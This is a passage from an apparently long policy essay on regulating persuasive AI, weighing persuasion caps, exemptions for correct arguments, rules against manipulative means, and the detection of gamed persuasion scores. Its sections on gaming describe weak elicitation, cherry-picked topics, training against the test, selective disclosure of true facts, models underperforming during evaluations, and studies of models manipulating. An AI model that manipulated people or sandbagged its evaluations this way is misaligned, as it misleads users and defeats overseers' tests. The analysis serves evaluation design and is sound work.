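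*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects both the Martingale Score and the movement test for this problem. The researchers had five leading models choose laboratory experiments, then showed them the results from existing data. On every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs, the models overreacted to new results, especially the first batch, and did not become entrenched. This is compatible with the findings of He and colleagues, because their models were mostly reasoning without new evidence. But the difference suggests that a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another, and a conversation with a persuader is different from both.

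*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a way to train models to satisfy the martingale condition by teaching them to predict the belief they would eventually settle on, so that they can state it at the start. This might make a model's answers more consistent, but it doesn't make them correct. A model that never changed its beliefs would get a perfect score of zero on the slope, the intercept and the movement test.

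### Whether methods carry over from questions with answers

Finnveden hopes researchers can find ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then apply them to areas such as philosophy. For example, if Davidson's search for symmetric techniques produced good advice about which arguments to distrust, Finnveden thinks that advice would also help in those areas.

This is plausible for some faults, such as changing the meaning of a word halfway through an argument, which is as bad in ethics as in physics. Finnveden also suggests that an AI could search for contradictions in a person's views, or for cases where they hold one argument to a stricter standard than another. Neither task requires an agreed answer, and researchers could test whether such help makes people more accurate by using questions that have agreed answers.

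The evidence that methods carry over from one subject to another is weak, even when both subjects have answers. The Martingale Score tracked accuracy in forecasting but not in paper reviews. Debate improved people's judgments on the topics they heard debated, but researchers found no reliable improvement on related topics.

Moral arguments may also be good or bad for different reasons than factual ones. A detector trained on science questions might learn that emotional stories usually accompany false answers. It would then flag a former slave's account of slavery, which is emotional but also gives evidence of what slavery does to people. Such a detector could favour whichever side of a moral debate made the less emotional arguments.

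Researchers could test whether a method works on other subjects before anyone relied on it in ethics. They might develop it on science questions, then try it unchanged on forecasts and historical disputes. If it got worse the further the subject was from science, a regulator would have little reason to trust it on moral questions. If it held up across very different subjects, that would be some evidence for it, though Dai's objection would still apply because nobody could check its results on moral questions. Finnveden's hope seems reasonable for rejecting bad arguments but much weaker for recognising good ones, since an argument with no familiar fault can still be wrong.

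A regulator who wants people to accept such a method should choose it early. Finnveden observes that nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour in many controversies, so people on opposite sides might agree now to give a method significant weight. Once its verdicts are known, people who dislike them will have a reason to deny that the method is reliable.

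## Deciding whether correct arguments should be exempt

A cap strict enough to stop a dangerous persuader may also hold back someone who is right. A law could treat correct arguments in at least four ways:

- A blind cap limits how far a persuader may move people, whether or not its arguments are correct.
- A cap with an exemption sets the same limit but lifts it for arguments that an official body certifies as correct.
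- A truth-independent limit covers only the part of the effect that a persuader would have on either side of a question.
- A rule about means bans deception and the exploitation of people's weaknesses, and allows any effect that a persuader can achieve without them.

All four have difficulty with the case of a slaveholding society in which one free adult in ten supports abolition. A campaigner there has a sound argument for abolition and an AI system to spread it. Most listeners find the conclusion repugnant, and many of them live off slave labour. The officials who enforce the law share the listeners' view, so they don't know that the campaigner is right. In tests, the system moves people 12 points towards abolition when it argues for abolition, and 4 points towards slavery when it defends slavery.

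### A cap that ignores correctness

A blind cap of 10 points would bar the campaigner's system. An official who secretly favoured abolition would have to reach the same decision as one who owned slaves, because both would be reading the same number. The main attraction of a blind cap is that officials can enforce it without deciding which moral views are true, so it gives no one the power to choose which views may spread.

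Some philosophers think that changing people's minds can wrong them even if the change is for the better. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas, 2024) defends a right against interference with one's mind, similar to the right against interference with one's body. A surgeon may not operate on someone without consent just because the operation would help, and a persuader might not be justified just by being right. But Douglas infers the right from intuitions about particular cases, and it isn't obvious that someone who agreed to hear an argument has suffered any interference.

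Giving people good reasons can also be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic if the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to weigh reasons about their own good. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that such persuasion can be wrong, but thinks it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that any paternalism in such persuasion is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of their own understanding.

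These complaints are weak in the abolition case, because the campaigner is arguing for the sake of the slaves. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, presumes that trying to change political beliefs central to someone's identity is disrespectful. But he allows that the presumption can fail if that person's aims wrong others, as when racist beliefs help someone keep power. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that giving up on persuading people about moral matters because you distrust their reasoning is itself paternalistic. A legislature that adopted a blind cap for that reason would face the same charge.

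The practical objection is more serious, because a blind cap slows the correction of whatever errors a society already has. Suppose the campaigner's system would convert 12 percent of the remaining opponents of abolition each year, but only 4 percent if weakened to comply with the cap, and nobody changes back. Abolition would win a majority in the fifth year without the cap and in the fifteenth with it, and the slaves would suffer for those ten extra years. The cap also doesn't limit habit, law and income, which keep people attached to slavery without any persuasion.

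A defender of the cap can reply that the campaigner can still make the argument and loses only the extra force the machine adds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did about as well as coached debaters, so a capped system could still make a good case. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who are already powerful. The slaveholders could probably afford more AI than the abolitionists, and a blind cap would restrain the slaveholders too. But the benefits of AI persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, depend on what it displaces. If the campaigner's system would mostly displace newspapers and sermons that defend slavery, the cap could do a lot of harm.

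### What Mill's defence of free discussion implies

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against suppressing opinions. The suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and anyone who forbids it because they are sure it is false assumes that they can't be wrong. Even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if nobody contests it. Mill considers the reply that governments must act on their best judgment, as they do when they levy taxes. He answers that we may presume an opinion is true if people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but not in order to stop them from trying.

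A cap doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so it doesn't directly violate Mill's principle. But if the cap were so low that no argument for abolition could ever win a majority, slaveholders could not be more confident in their view because it had survived debate. Mill's reasoning therefore suggests that any cap must be high enough for a sound argument to eventually overturn a majority.

In some cases "eventually" would be too late. Mill rejects the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution, and lists religious movements that rulers successfully put down. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until they do so at a time when it can survive. This may take centuries, and an irreversible decision could cut the process short. If the slaveholding society were about to adopt a permanent constitution, a ten-year delay could make slavery permanent. But a strong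 persuader could also make a false view permanent by spreading it just before the decision. The risk of a permanent mistake is therefore a better reason to postpone the decision than to lift the cap.

### Who would certify an argument as correct

An exemption would help the campaigner only if the officials could see that the argument was sound. In the slaveholding society, they would refuse to certify it and might well certify the standard defences of slavery, which would leave the cap in force only for dissenters. Appointing wise and sincere officials might not prevent this. Mill thought the emperor Marcus Aurelius had good grounds to consider himself the most enlightened man of his time. Yet he authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve society.

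The officials might exempt useful or harmless arguments so that they don't have to judge truth. Mill answers that people can dispute an opinion's usefulness as much as its truth, so the officials would still need to be infallible.

A body that certifies arguments should grant exemptions only if it can tell which moral arguments are correct. But if it can, it already has the answers that a long reflection is supposed to find, so it could announce them and nobody would need to persuade anyone. A similar doubt applies to the long reflection as a whole, because anyone who could screen out every bad influence and let in every good one might know enough to work out the result in advance.

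The first half of the dilemma fails if checking an argument is easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. A body could certify a proof that it would never have thought of, so it would still depend on other people to bring it arguments. Persuasion would also still be necessary after the body announced the answer, since slaveholders wouldn't free their slaves just because a committee told them to.

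Moral arguments can only partly be checked this way. A body could check whether the conclusion of the case for abolition follows from its premises, and whether its factual claims about slaves' lives are accurate. But it has no comparable way to check a premise such as "nobody may own a being who can reason and suffer". A slaveholder can accept that the argument is valid but reject this premise because he dislikes the conclusion. The body would also have to know whether a good counterargument exists, and finding one may be as hard as finding the original argument.

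Even a fairly reliable body would certify many unsound arguments. Suppose that one in 20 arguments for widely hated moral views is sound, and that the body judges nine in ten arguments correctly. Out of 1,000 such arguments, it would certify 45 of the 50 sound ones and 95 of the 950 unsound ones, so about two thirds of its certificates would be wrong. Persuaders would also look for unsound arguments that fool the body, and the exemption would then let them use those arguments at full strength.

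So the second half of the dilemma holds for most moral questions. A body could still help listeners by publishing its findings on an argument's logic and facts, but it shouldn't lift the cap based on those findings.

### Limiting only the persuasion that works for either side

The part of the system's effect that doesn't depend on truth is the average of its two shifts, or 8 points, so under a limit of 9 points the campaigner could use the system whatever the officials think of slavery.

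Davidson's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric techniques supports this design. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had popularised a version of the distinction five years earlier. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander (2017) counts logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, and violence, stirring rhetoric and well-made documentaries as symmetric ones. Someone who relies on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence, for example because their side happened to have better film-makers. A truth-independent limit would restrict symmetric weapons for both sides and leave more room for asymmetric ones.

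It would also help protect experts' judgment. Experts can usually treat being persuaded as evidence, because sound arguments in their field persuade them more often than unsound ones. Suppose half the arguments an expert hears are sound, and she accepts 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. An argument that persuades her then has an 80 percent chance of being sound. If an AI can persuade her with 95 percent of sound arguments and 90 percent of unsound ones, that chance falls to about 51 percent, and she learns almost nothing from being persuaded.

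A sensible expert in that position would stop changing their mind in response to arguments, as many laypeople already do when a clever stranger argues with them. In the slaveholding society, the few people who could see that the campaigner's argument was sound might refuse to act on it, because equally convincing arguments had misled them before. A blind cap wouldn't fix this, because if it cut both of the AI's success rates to 30 percent, being persuaded would be no evidence that the AI was right.

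One objection is that an AI this persuasive would know more than the experts, so nobody would need them. That may be true in chemistry, where people can test what the AI tells them, but it is less reassuring in ethics, where people would have only their own judgment to decide whether to trust the AI's.

A bigger problem is that the average doesn't show which side benefits. If the listeners' prejudices were stronger, the same system might move them 3 points when it argues for abolition and 13 when it argues for slavery. The average would still be 8, so the limit would allow it. Alexander claims an advantage for the right side only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he says such conditions may never occur. People who live off slave labour fall far short of them. Reasoning may also favour the wrong side on some questions, for instance when a custom works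 well for reasons nobody can put into words.

The limit could even bar a better argument for abolition, because a large enough shift towards one side can push the average over the limit even if the system persuades nobody of the other. The officials can't cap only the shift towards the false side, since they don't know which side that is. They could cap the smaller of the two shifts, but then a system that could persuade people only in favour of slavery would pass as easily as one that could persuade them only in favour of abolition.

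### A rule about means

Under a rule about means, the campaigner could move people 12 points, or 40, as long as the system was honest and didn't exploit anyone's weaknesses. Existing law on manipulative AI is closer to this design than to a cap. The rule addresses what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harms, which come from how someone persuades people, rather than outcome harms, which come from what people then believe or do. This design gives sound arguments the clearest protection, since nobody has to weaken a good argument because it is persuasive.

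It is difficult to decide which means of persuasion to ban. Banning only false statements would be too narrow. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) describes a case in which Daphne knows that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in its window says so, and that nobody has mentioned a closure. Each statement is true and gives him reasonable evidence that the shop is open, but she has still misled him. Mitchell argues elsewhere that a persuader can also mislead people by choosing which audience sees which argument, even if every argument is rational.

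People can wrong a listener in this way even when their conclusion is true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna discussing abortion with Bob. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her view, but she leaves them out because she thinks they would lead him into error. Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob, because he hasn't agreed to let her filter the evidence and the method works only if he doesn't know about it. He exempts people whose listeners know they are advocates, such as politicians and salespeople.

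The campaigner faces a similar choice. Abolition would ruin many of the listeners financially, but the campaigner thinks this has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong. If the AI hides the financial loss while seeming to have a frank discussion, it manipulates the listeners by Breakey's standard. If it says at the start that it is arguing for abolition, it probably doesn't manipulate them. The rule could therefore require this notice, although the notice would probably make the AI less persuasive.

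Mill doubted that the law could police the manner of an argument. People tend to call an opponent unfair whenever the attack is hard to answer. They also constantly commit the worst offences, such as suppressing facts or misrepresenting the other side, in good faith. He thought that in practice society would restrain harsh language only when it attacked the prevailing opinion. In the slaveholding society, officials might treat an abolitionist's appeal to pity as exploitation and a slaveholder's warning about revolts as useful information.

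AI makes this objection easier to answer, because officials can test a system without proving that anyone acted in bad faith. They could have the same system argue both sides with the same techniques and check whether the judges flag the abolitionist transcripts more often. If so, the judges are probably reacting to the conclusion. This test would expose unequal enforcement, but officials would still have to want to correct it.

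A strict rule could also ban methods that reduce prejudice. Marshall discusses experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which canvassers listened to voters without judging them and exchanged personal stories about people who face exclusion. Conversations of about ten minutes shifted attitudes towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants by several percentage points for several months. Marshall thinks this method is manipulative on its face, because the canvassers seem open-minded when they aren't and don't disclose their training in the psychology of stories, but that the good it does plausibly justifies the method. The campaigner might need this kind of conversation to get slaveholders to listen.

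AI systems create another difficulty because people usually judge deception and manipulation partly by what the speaker intended. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the problem of how to judge influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. A chatbot might leave out awkward facts because its training rewarded pleasant answers, even though nobody wanted it to mislead people. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a person's decision-making, which officials can test without knowing what anyone intended.

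The most serious gap in the rule is that it allows honest mistakes. An AI could sincerely hold a subtly wrong moral theory, tell no lies, disclose its aim, and persuade nearly everyone. If people then acted irreversibly on the theory, the rule would not have prevented the mistake, because it restricts only how the AI persuades.

Combining the last two designs looks better than using any of the four alone. The rule about means would apply everywhere, and systems that advise on irreversible decisions would also face a limit that applies whether or not their arguments are correct. The campaigner could use the AI openly under both. An honest but mistaken system would also pass the limit if it was persuasive only on the wrong side, so irreversible decisions would still need to be delayed.

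### People who shield themselves

All four designs restrict persuaders, but listeners can also block correct arguments. A slaveholder could tell his AI assistant to block abolitionist messages, as Finnveden fears people will do with views they find reprehensible. The campaigner would then never reach him, however lenient the law. Finnveden adds that communities may pressure their members to filter what they hear. Someone curious about abolition could then face awkward questions for leaving the filter off.

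In the past, people often lost influence because of their false beliefs, which gave them a reason to correct their mistakes. Finnveden thinks this pressure could disappear if people hand over their decisions to AI. The slaveholder's AI could use accurate information to run his estate profitably while he kept believing whatever he liked about the people who worked there.

Forcing him to listen would be a poor solution. It would interfere with his mind much more clearly than an argument he had agreed to hear, and the officials who chose what everyone must hear would have as much power as those who certify arguments. Banning all filters would also leave people exposed to the manipulation that the law is meant to stop.

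A better rule might let assistants filter messages by method but not by conclusion. A developer could test whether an assistant follows this rule by sending it pairs of messages that use the same techniques to argue for opposite views. If the assistant blocks the abolitionist message much more often than its counterpart, it is filtering by conclusion. Finnveden also suggests training AI systems to pass ideological Turing tests, which means presenting a view so well that its supporters can't tell the presenter doesn't share it. The slaveholder's assistant could then give him the best case for abolition whenever he asked, without letting the campaigner's system talk to him directly.

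This would help people who are willing to ask, but a slaveholder who was certain that abolition was wicked would have no reason to ask. His assistant could follow every rule without ever presenting the argument to him.

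## Finding out whether a score has been gamed

Under any of these designs, a developer gains from a low score. This creates a problem known as Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to push it in a particular direction. For example, a school that drills its pupils on past exam papers may improve its results without improving their understanding of the subject. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

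A developer can lower a persuasion score by making its system less persuasive, which is the purpose of a cap. It can also lower the score while leaving the system just as persuasive outside the test. AI companies are already arguing about a similar problem with a different measure.

### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity as a shared measure for limiting how capable AI models become. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Companies would agree on limits and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that the proposal gives no figure for the limit and doesn't define the safety milestone. But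 perplexity sums up general ability in one number, and it has stayed informative while models outgrew many other tests.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Companies measure loss, a figure equivalent to perplexity, after a model has learned from a large body of text but before reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, at 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

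The second drawback is that a company could game the loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, Kaplan argues that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as good. This would cost the company almost nothing, because nobody buys a model for its loss. To get a worse capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

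Finally, a limit on the first stage of training might push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan considers riskier. Ivanov used 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress would continue through the second stage despite the limit. At a fixed perplexity, their capability still rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best such models (interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, even if nobody gamed it.

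Scores are also hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the measure but notes that the score depends on a company's data and on how its models divide text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would track several measures together and place outside auditors inside the companies.

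A persuasion score avoids the first drawback, because an opinion-shift experiment tests the finished system. Whether it is as easy to game depends on what customers pay for. A campaign that buys a persuasive chatbot wants votes, so a developer that really reduced the chatbot's persuasive force would lose sales. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to lower only the score. Few people choose a general assistant because it persuades them, but a real reduction might hurt its sales too, because chatbots in the 2025 experiments were persuasive largely because they supplied a lot of information, which users value.

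### Weak elicitation

The easiest way for a developer to get a low score is to make little effort to get a high one. In the 2025 experiments, telling models to be persuasive persuaded people less than telling them to concentrate on facts. Under a cap of 10 points, a developer that tested only the first instruction would have passed, and any customer could have exceeded the cap by typing the second. A developer could also test its system with short, slow replies and then sell it without those restrictions.

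A score that keeps rising as testers put in more effort is a sign of weak elicitation. If the tenth set of instructions beats the ninth by a point, the eleventh may well do better. The best countermeasure is to have an outside team repeat the search and to pay it more for a higher score. The team should be able to do whatever a determined customer could, which may include training the model for persuasion. If the team easily beats the developer's figure, the developer didn't search hard enough.

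Outside testers still need the company's permission to see material, and often to publish it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Persuasion testers would need at least that right, because a developer could reasonably want to keep its most persuasive instructions secret.

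A model may also perform below its ability during a test, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one even when the testers have done their best.

### Convenient topics, audiences and controls

Suppose a system moves people by 10 points on average, but its effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer that tries 100 topics and submits only the ten on which the system persuades least would report an effect of roughly 5 points. It could get a similarly low score by recruiting people who already agree with the system's side, or by giving the control group a persuasive leaflet.

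A developer could also run an honest test several times and submit only the lowest result. With 500 people in each group, and an initial rating from each person to improve precision, the standard error is about 1 point, so the lowest of five results would be about 1.2 points too low on average.

To catch these tricks, a regulator can run its own test on topics it draws at random after the developer has handed over the system. If both sides drew ten topics at random and recruited 500 people per group, their results would differ by 5 points or more only about one time in 100. A gap that size would be good evidence that the developer had hand-picked its topics or audience. The regulator should also specify the audience and the control condition, and require developers to register every test before running it.

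Once a developer knows the held-out topics, it can train on them, so the regulator needs new ones for each test. Repeating a few old topics is still worthwhile. If a system has become much less persuasive on the old topics than on comparable new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the old ones.

### Many small contacts

A company can also stay under a cap by spreading its influence over many small contacts. Suppose each contact with one of its products moves people by 0.5 points, and 20 contacts add up to 10 points. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size example, a regulator would need about 16,500 people per group to detect the effect of one contact, but only about 40 per group to detect the effect of all 20. Testing the total effect is therefore fairer and costs much less.

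The contacts could come from several systems, such as a search tool, a companion and a customer-service agent, each passing its own test. One sign of this in the company's records is repeated contact with the same people on the same topic, always pushing them in the same direction. To measure the combined effect, the company could randomly assign some consenting users to neutral versions of all its products for a few months, then compare their views with everyone else's. If one client hires several companies, the regulator would have to add up that client's contacts across all of them.

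It is still unclear whether small effects add up this neatly, and eight weeks of quiet persuasion barely moved people in Kalla's field experiment.

### Training against the test

A developer that knows how the regulator measures persuasion can train a system to do badly on that measure alone. For example, suppose the cap applies to how far the system shifts people's ratings on a 100-point scale. The developer might train the system to shift ratings by 9 points instead of 12 while still raising the share of people who sign a petition by as much as before, so the system would be just as useful to a client who wanted signatures.

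A sudden difference between outcomes after an update is the obvious sign of gaming, but it isn't conclusive, because outcomes can differ without it. In the petition experiments, effects on opinions and on signatures were almost unrelated even though nobody was gaming a score. It would be stronger evidence if the tested outcome fell just after the law took effect while all the untested outcomes stayed the same.

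The regulator can make this kind of training less rewarding by choosing at random which outcome to measure after the developer has submitted the system. The options might include ratings, petition signatures, donations and opinions a month later. To be sure of passing, a developer would have to lower all of them, which would make the system less persuasive.

### True statements, selectively chosen

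Some gaming leaves no false statement for a fact-checker to find. Daphne misled Charles about the shop by telling him only true things. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a precise definition of what she did. In informational persuasion, a persuader discloses only some of the facts, or presents public facts in a particular frame, in order to raise the listener's belief in a claim. Written as a mathematical problem, the question is whether some selection R from the available facts F raises the probability of the claim E to a target p:

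Is there an R ⊆ F such that P(E | R) ≥ p?

Wojtowicz concludes that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given selection reaches the target is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because facts interact. If a witness saw a man outside a burgled shop, that counts against the man until you learn that he works next door, so a persuader can't judge each fact separately.

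The printed proof has a gap. It rewrites exact cover, a known hard puzzle, as a persuasion problem, but it assumes that if no element is common to all the sets in a group, then no two of them overlap. The conclusion still holds because the proof can use another hard puzzle, set cover, instead. In set cover, the task is to find at most k sets that together contain every item on a list. Each set becomes a fact that rules out its items as alternatives to the claim but also slightly weakens the claim itself. With suitable probabilities, the persuader can reach the target only by ruling out every alternative on the list with at most k facts, which is equivalent to solving the set cover puzzle.

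This means an inspector enforcing a cap can easily confirm that a particular selection of facts exceeds the limit, but has no quick general way to confirm that no selection does. The result also suggests that people accept others' selections because they would take too long to work out the implications of the facts themselves.

Selecting facts is easy when they don't interact, as Wojtowicz acknowledges. Suppose there are 20 independent, true facts about a claim. Twelve support it, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. The other eight count against it, and each divides the odds by 1.5. A listener starts at even odds and updates correctly on the facts they hear, but doesn't consider that someone may have selected them.

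| Facts the listener hears | Odds for the claim | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5 to 1 | 84% |
| The 12 in favour | 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1 | 99% |
| 10 in favour and 2 against | 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1 | 96% |
| The 8 against | 1 to 1.5⁸ ≈ 1 to 26 | 4% |

Together, the 20 facts justify about 84 percent confidence in the claim. A persuader who mentions only the 12 favourable facts brings the listener to about 99 percent, and every statement passes a fact check. In log-odds, this one-sided case is exactly three times as strong as the full evidence. A persuader on the other side could bring the listener down to 4 percent by mentioning only the other 8 facts.

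Listeners rarely know that there are 20 facts or that the persuader will mention every favourable one. A listener who knew both could work out that the eight missing facts were unfavourable and arrive at 84 percent.

Selection also misleads the listener more when the persuader has time to say more. If the persuader could mention only four favourable facts, the listener would end up at 84 percent, the same as after hearing everything. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation can make a far more lopsided case.

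A two-sided test would reveal the problem even if the inspector didn't know which side was right. A system that always shared all 20 facts would leave listeners at 84 percent whichever side the inspector assigned it. The selective system would leave them at 99 or 4 percent, depending on the side, a gap of about 95 points. Such a gap rules out a system that simply reports the evidence, but it doesn't prove selective disclosure, since flattery or pressure could also produce one.

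The inspector could find out how much of the gap comes from omitted facts by telling listeners afterwards what the system left out. If their belief falls from 99 to 84 percent, the omissions account for those 15 points.

An inspector could also have an independent team list the relevant facts in advance, then count which ones the system uses. If 12 of 20 listed facts were favourable, a system choosing 12 at random would pick all the favourable ones about once in 126,000 tries. Replacing two of them with unfavourable facts would make the selection look more balanced, but a random choice would be at least that one-sided only about 1.5 percent of the time.

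Counting works less well on real arguments, because facts vary in importance and a good advocate will leave out weak ones. When facts interact, leaving out one, such as where the man works, can mislead people completely. A system that mentions every fact can still frame the facts to suit its side, which Wojtowicz treats as mathematically the same problem. To correct that, the inspector would have to show listeners a rival interpretation of the same facts, since the system left nothing out.

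### Rankings that change with the task

Even a score that hasn't been gamed may describe only the task that produced it. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios covering six kinds of task. The models had to sell a product while answering a buyer's factual questions about it, argue the false side of a debate before three AI jurors, and bargain over tokens. They also had to contribute to a village's common fund, rate candidates while secretly connected to one of them, and sort a user's email under instructions that discouraged passing on messages about a certain topic.

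The researchers ranked the models on each of the first five tasks by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it. They then compared each pair of rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the two are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debate task manipulated least in the selling task.

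With only six models, each of these correlations is very imprecise. Some models could still be modestly more manipulative across all tasks, though a strong tendency is unlikely. The tasks also mostly measured whether models tried to manipulate, rather than whether they succeeded, and the targets were AI models or scripts. So the study doesn't show that a model's power to persuade people varies as much between tasks, although the petition experiments give some reason to expect it.

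If a law used a single manipulation score, a developer could choose the task on which its model looked best. For example, the model that did worst in the debate was the least manipulative salesperson of the six, and its developer could truthfully advertise it as such. A regulator should therefore test a system on the tasks that customers will use it for and report the results separately. If the law needs one number, the highest result is safer than the average, though chance will tend to inflate it slightly.

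Zaman and colleagues also found that different conditions drove manipulation in different tasks. When a model had to distort facts, as in selling or debating, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most. When it could misrepresent its intentions or take manipulative actions, its instructions and rewards mattered more. The researchers correctly predicted that the email task would follow the second pattern. A test that varied only the instructions would have missed most of the variation in selling, because a defective product made far more difference there.

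In four of the tasks, the researchers raised the stakes only in words, for example by telling the model that its performance depended on a certain goal, and this made little difference. In bargaining, they deducted a penalty from the model's payoff when it lied, and the five models trained to reason step by step almost stopped lying when the penalty was high. A developer that responds to a bad score by telling its model that it will be graded on honesty may therefore have changed very little, so the regulator should run the test again before accepting the fix.

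## Setting the limit and enforcing it

A regulator with a score it trusts still has to decide what the cap covers. A law could limit the same chatbot as a model in a laboratory, as a product with millions of users, or as the tool of a paid campaign.

### Where a limit can apply

| What the cap covers | Who could measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release | The developer, outside testers or a regulator | Changes that customers make later |
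| A product in use | The company, by comparing random groups of consenting users | Influence before the results arrive |
| A paid campaign | The campaign or its AI supplier, by leaving some voters uncontacted at random | Effects too small to detect |
| A single conversation | Nobody, though software can check its length and content | How far that person moved |
| A person's total exposure | Perhaps the person's own AI assistant | Anything the assistant doesn't see |

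A cap on the model is the easiest to enforce, because one test covers every product built on the model and the regulator can still stop its release. After release, outsiders need continued access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps AI companies show they comply with EU law, generally requires them to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

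Campaigns are much harder to measure. In the earlier example of a campaign that texted 100,000 people, few replied and the average shift was 0.17 points. Detecting a shift that small would require surveying about 139,000 people per group. A regulator would do better to test the campaign's chatbot in a laboratory and record how many people it contacts.

A cap on total exposure would require a record of nearly everything a person reads and hears, and whoever held that record could use it to manipulate them. An assistant could keep the record on the person's own device and warn them when one source repeatedly pushed them in the same direction. This would work as a voluntary service, but requiring it by law would amount to surveillance.

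### Deciding near the threshold

Suppose the cap is 10 points, and the test has 1,000 people in the AI group and 1,000 in the control group. After the first ratings are taken into account, people's final ratings still vary with a standard deviation of 16 points. The standard error is

16 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.72 points.

A strict rule would make the developer show that the true effect is below the cap. The regulator would add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate to get a one-sided 95 percent upper bound, and the system would pass only if that bound were under 10. The estimate would therefore have to be below about 8.8, or below about 9.4 with 4,000 people per group.

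The regulator could instead pass any system whose estimate is below 10. Or it could fail a system only if the lower bound is above 10, which means an estimate above about 11.2. The table shows how often a system would pass under each rule, with 1,000 people per group.

| True effect | Upper bound must be below 10 | Estimate must be below 10 | Fails only if lower bound is above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
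| 8 points | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 9 points | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 10 points | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 11 points | Under 1% | 8% | 60% |
| 12 points | Under 1% | Under 1% | 13% |

The strict rule blocks most systems with a true effect of 9 points, even though they are legal. A developer can fix this by paying for a bigger test. With 4,000 people per group, such a system would pass 87 percent of the time. The lenient rule instead gives developers a reason to run small tests. With only 100 people per group, a system with a true effect of 13 points would pass more than 60 percent of the time.

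That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer when it seeks permission to release a system. But when a government fines a company, the government should normally have to prove that the company broke the law. A regulator could therefore use the strict rule for releases and the lenient one for penalties, as long as it sets the sample size for both. Systems that score between the two marks would get a larger test. For an ordinary assistant that the regulator can easily restrict later, a rule based on the estimate alone may be enough.

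Under the strict rule, a system with a true effect of exactly 10 points has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The regulator should therefore combine the data from every attempt.

The margin must also allow for the choice of topics. If the test uses ten randomly chosen topics and the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error rises to about 1.2 and the pass mark falls to about 8.0. Quadrupling the number of people would raise the pass mark only to 8.3, while using 100 topics with the original 1,000 people per group would raise it to 8.7.

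None of this covers under-elicitation. The EU code requires companies to add a safety margin for it to their own limits, but doesn't say how large the margin should be. One option is to base it on how far outside teams have beaten developers' own scores in the past.

### When the human baseline uses AI
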